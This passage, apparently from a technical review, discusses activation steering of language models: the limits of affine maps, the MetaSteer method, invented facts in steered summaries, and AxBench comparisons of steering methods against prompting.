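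Similarity to the prompt is also a loose measure of content. In one published example, the prompt mocks rival marches in Washington for attracting only a hundred people. The unsteered continuation repeats the insult and the low turnout. The steered continuation drops the insult but also the turnout, and says only that the marches involved people marching.

A test on stored activations suggests that the nonlinear part adds little. Simai and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from biographies, froze it, and then changed the gender encoded in the activations. On BERT, the classifier's accuracy was 78.2 percent after either mean matching or the autoencoder, and 74.0 percent after MiMiC. On the two larger models, accuracy after mean matching was about half a point higher than after the autoencoder and five or six points higher than after MiMiC. MiMiC had reduced bias most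 in Singh and colleagues' 2024 experiment on the same kind of biographies, but they retrained the classifier after steering. Keeping the classifier frozen is closer to what happens inside a steered language model.

This objection is about the affine form itself, and it is correct when the goal is to erase a property completely. For steering text, the nonlinear map has so far worked only slightly better than adding a vector.

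### A change that depends on context

An affine map with a matrix, such as MidSteer, already adjusts the change to the activation, but there are things that no affine map can do. Suppose an engineer wants to soften insults except inside quotations, and the activations record "insult" and "outside a quotation" along two separate directions. The map should change nothing unless both features are present. For any affine map, however,

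change(both) = change(first only) + change(second only) − change(neither)

The right-hand side is zero, so the map can't change the activation when both are present either. It could only do that if the model had an additional direction for the combination.

*MetaSteer* describes a method that can act on combinations of activations. It adds small trainable matrices to the four projections inside every attention layer and trains them once on pairs of responses with and without some concept. These matrices change the score that determines how much token i attends to token j by an amount proportional to zᵢMzⱼᵀ, where zᵢ and zⱼ are the two tokens' activations and M is a fixed matrix. Because this change depends on the product of two activations, the new weights have different effects in different contexts even though they stay fixed after training.

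This method is closer to fine-tuning a model to obey a certain kind of prompt than to steering, because the training changes the model's weights and the user has to write the concept into the prompt below the instruction. On AxBench it beat ordinary prompting on all six models tested, with combined scores of 1.51 to 1.62 against 0.97 to 1.53. But the rating for following the instruction fell on five of the six, including from 1.77 to 1.47 on Gemma 2 2B. These combined scores are also less strict than AxBench's own, because they combine average ratings, while AxBench combines the ratings of each answer before averaging.

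*MetaSteer* claims that steering changes the wording and organisation of a response while its broader purpose stays stable. No score for meaning supports this claim. The evidence is nine printed responses to two questions and an analysis of how activations move from one sentence to the next. Activations for responses to the same instruction moved in more similar directions (an average cosine of about 0.31) than they did when the sentences were shuffled (0.06). But the responses analysed appear to come from the AxBench training data, not from steered models, and the analysis includes no unsteered answers for comparison. It shows only that answers to the same question tend to develop alike.

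The printed responses support a weaker claim, that steering preserves the topic. For a question about how to lose weight, steering towards software installation produces instructions to download a meal-plan module and adjust the calorie settings. Steering towards structured data produces a list of categories such as "carbohydrates, proteins, fats" and almost no advice.

*MetaSteer*'s comparison of 150 concepts is more useful for judging affine maps. For each concept, it compares the average change in the activations with an ordinary difference of means. The two agreed best for broad changes, such as answering in Korean or adding emojis, and worst for ways of arguing, such as contrasting two viewpoints. Poor agreement doesn't rule out some other fixed direction, but the pattern fits the idea that a constant vector suits properties that run through a whole text better than properties that depend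 on how its parts relate. This is evidence against constant vectors, and perhaps against affine maps, but *MetaSteer* changes too many things at once to show that the affine form is what limits the simpler methods.

### Invented facts in summaries

Summaries are a good test of side effects because the source text determines what a summary may contain. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as they summarised chat conversations, news stories and scientific papers. They built each steering vector from 100 pairs of texts and tried strengths from −5 to 5. Steering controlled topic, sentiment and reading difficulty. Toxicity appeared only at strengths of about 2 or more, probably because safety training suppresses it, and at those strengths the text often just repeated toxic words.

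As the steering strength rose above about 2, the summaries got worse in two stages. First the models invented facts that fit the steering, such as happy events the article never mentioned. Then they began to repeat words associated with the property. The models invented more when steered on sentiment than on reading difficulty, and larger models could be steered more strongly before their summaries got worse.

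Invented facts would be hard to avoid with any method. A grim article contains few cheerful facts, so a very cheerful summary has to leave things out or make things up, whether the cheerfulness comes from a vector, a neural network or a prompt. Braun and colleagues found that prompting hardly affected quality, but the prompts usually changed the text less than strong steering did. A fair comparison would use equally cheerful summaries from both methods.

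Steering one property affected the others less than one might expect. Steering towards toxicity also made summaries more negative, but steering sentiment left toxicity about the same, and the other pairs barely interacted. If overlap between the directions were the only cause, we would expect some spillover both ways, because the angle between two directions is the same in either order. Braun and colleagues point out that negative text needn't be toxic. Safety training may also have kept toxicity down.

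Screening test prompts can make spillover look smaller than it is. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) keeps a set of test prompts only if steering a behaviour changes that behaviour at least 1.5 times as much as any other. This ensures that steering affects the intended behaviour most, but it probably also excludes some of the cases with the most spillover.

Another problem, which averages hide, is that the same vector can work on one input and fail on the next. Braun and colleagues cite earlier studies in which effects varied widely and sometimes went the wrong way. Their own figures don't show how common this is in summaries. At strength 1, the average sentiment of Llama 1B's news summaries rose from −0.08 to 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a spread of about 0.5 both before and after steering. Much of that spread must come from differences between the articles,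 so finding out how often steering fails would require the change in sentiment for each article.

Effects are uneven partly because a constant vector adds the same shift to every input. A matrix, gate or threshold can adjust the shift to the input. Braun and colleagues' threshold reduced the damage to the text but also weakened control of the property. Spillover and invention are problems for steering in general, because they arise wherever the property is tied to the content.

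### Prompting on AxBench

The most damaging comparison for steering is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether steering beats prompting. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and gave each method 144 training examples per concept. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept. Under each method, the model then answered ten ordinary instructions per concept. For steering, the study used half of these instructions to choose the best of 14 strengths and the other half to measure the result.

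The table gives each method's average steering score, from 0 to 2, and how well it detects the concept in existing text, measured as the probability that it ranks a text with the concept above one without it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into thousands of features, most of them inactive at any time. LoRA is a common way to fine-tune a model with few new parameters.

| Method | Detection | Steering, average | Steering, Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 |
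|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 0.777 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.191 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.108 |

The difference of means was the best detector but a poor steering vector, and the gap between detection and steering was even larger for the linear probe. A direction that works well for detecting a property may therefore do little to change the text.

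The table also shows that the difference of means does badly mainly because it computes its vector from averages, not because the map is affine. ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a constant vector, but Wu and colleagues train that vector to make example texts with the concept more probable, which more than doubles the score. LoReFT, which they count as fine-tuning, is itself a trained low-rank affine map.

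### Better layers, data and training

Part of the gap may come from how Wu and colleagues set up the test. Layer choice matters, since the difference of means scored 0.322 at layer 20 of the larger model and 0.158 at layer 31. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) warns that testing at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable even when a strong intervention exists elsewhere. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) reduces the search by ranking layers with a simple statistic and testing only the top three. When the vector came from activations averaged over many tokens, this recovered a median of 100 percent of the best layer's improvement with 15 steered runs instead of 110.

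But a bad layer can't explain most of the gap. *DIAL* (2026) reports that its trained steering method works equally well at layers 16 and 20 of Gemma 2 9B and much worse at layer 30. If the same holds for a difference of means, AxBench tested it at a good layer, where it still scored 0.322 against 1.075 for prompting.

The training data is a more likely cause. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept, while the Gemma model wrote the examples without it, in reply to different instructions. The difference between the averages therefore mixes the concept with the change in writer and instructions, much as the restaurant example mixed sentiment with topic. Nobody seems to have measured how much this hurt results on AxBench. *Genesis Steering* (2026) shows that the choice of examples can matter. At one strength, vectors built from different selections of 128 examples succeeded between 70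 and 99 percent of the time. A random selection also reached 99 percent, though, so avoiding bad examples may matter more than finding ideal ones.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that better selection and labelling of features brings sparse autoencoders close to LoRA on AxBench. They still score below prompting in Wu and colleagues' results. The prompting score looks reliable, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the measurement on Gemma 2 9B and got 1.079.

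Newer trained methods have closed the gap with prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains an intervention to reproduce a prompt's effect on the activations, and it beat prompting at layer 20 of both Gemma models. It gained by making the text express the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the question. *DIAL* was about level with prompting, scoring 1.03 to 1.05 against prompting's 1.06. The AxBench results are therefore no longer evidence against steering in general, only against steering vectors computed from averages.

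Prompting and steering also work together. Adding DIAL to a prompt raised the score to between 1.21 and 1.23. In the summarisation experiments, Gemma 12B needed a strength of about 1.5 to move average sentiment halfway to either extreme, but only 0.5 when also prompted for the same sentiment. The lower strength matters because strong steering made the models invent facts. At strengths above 1, however, combining the two damaged topic-focused summaries more than steering alone did.
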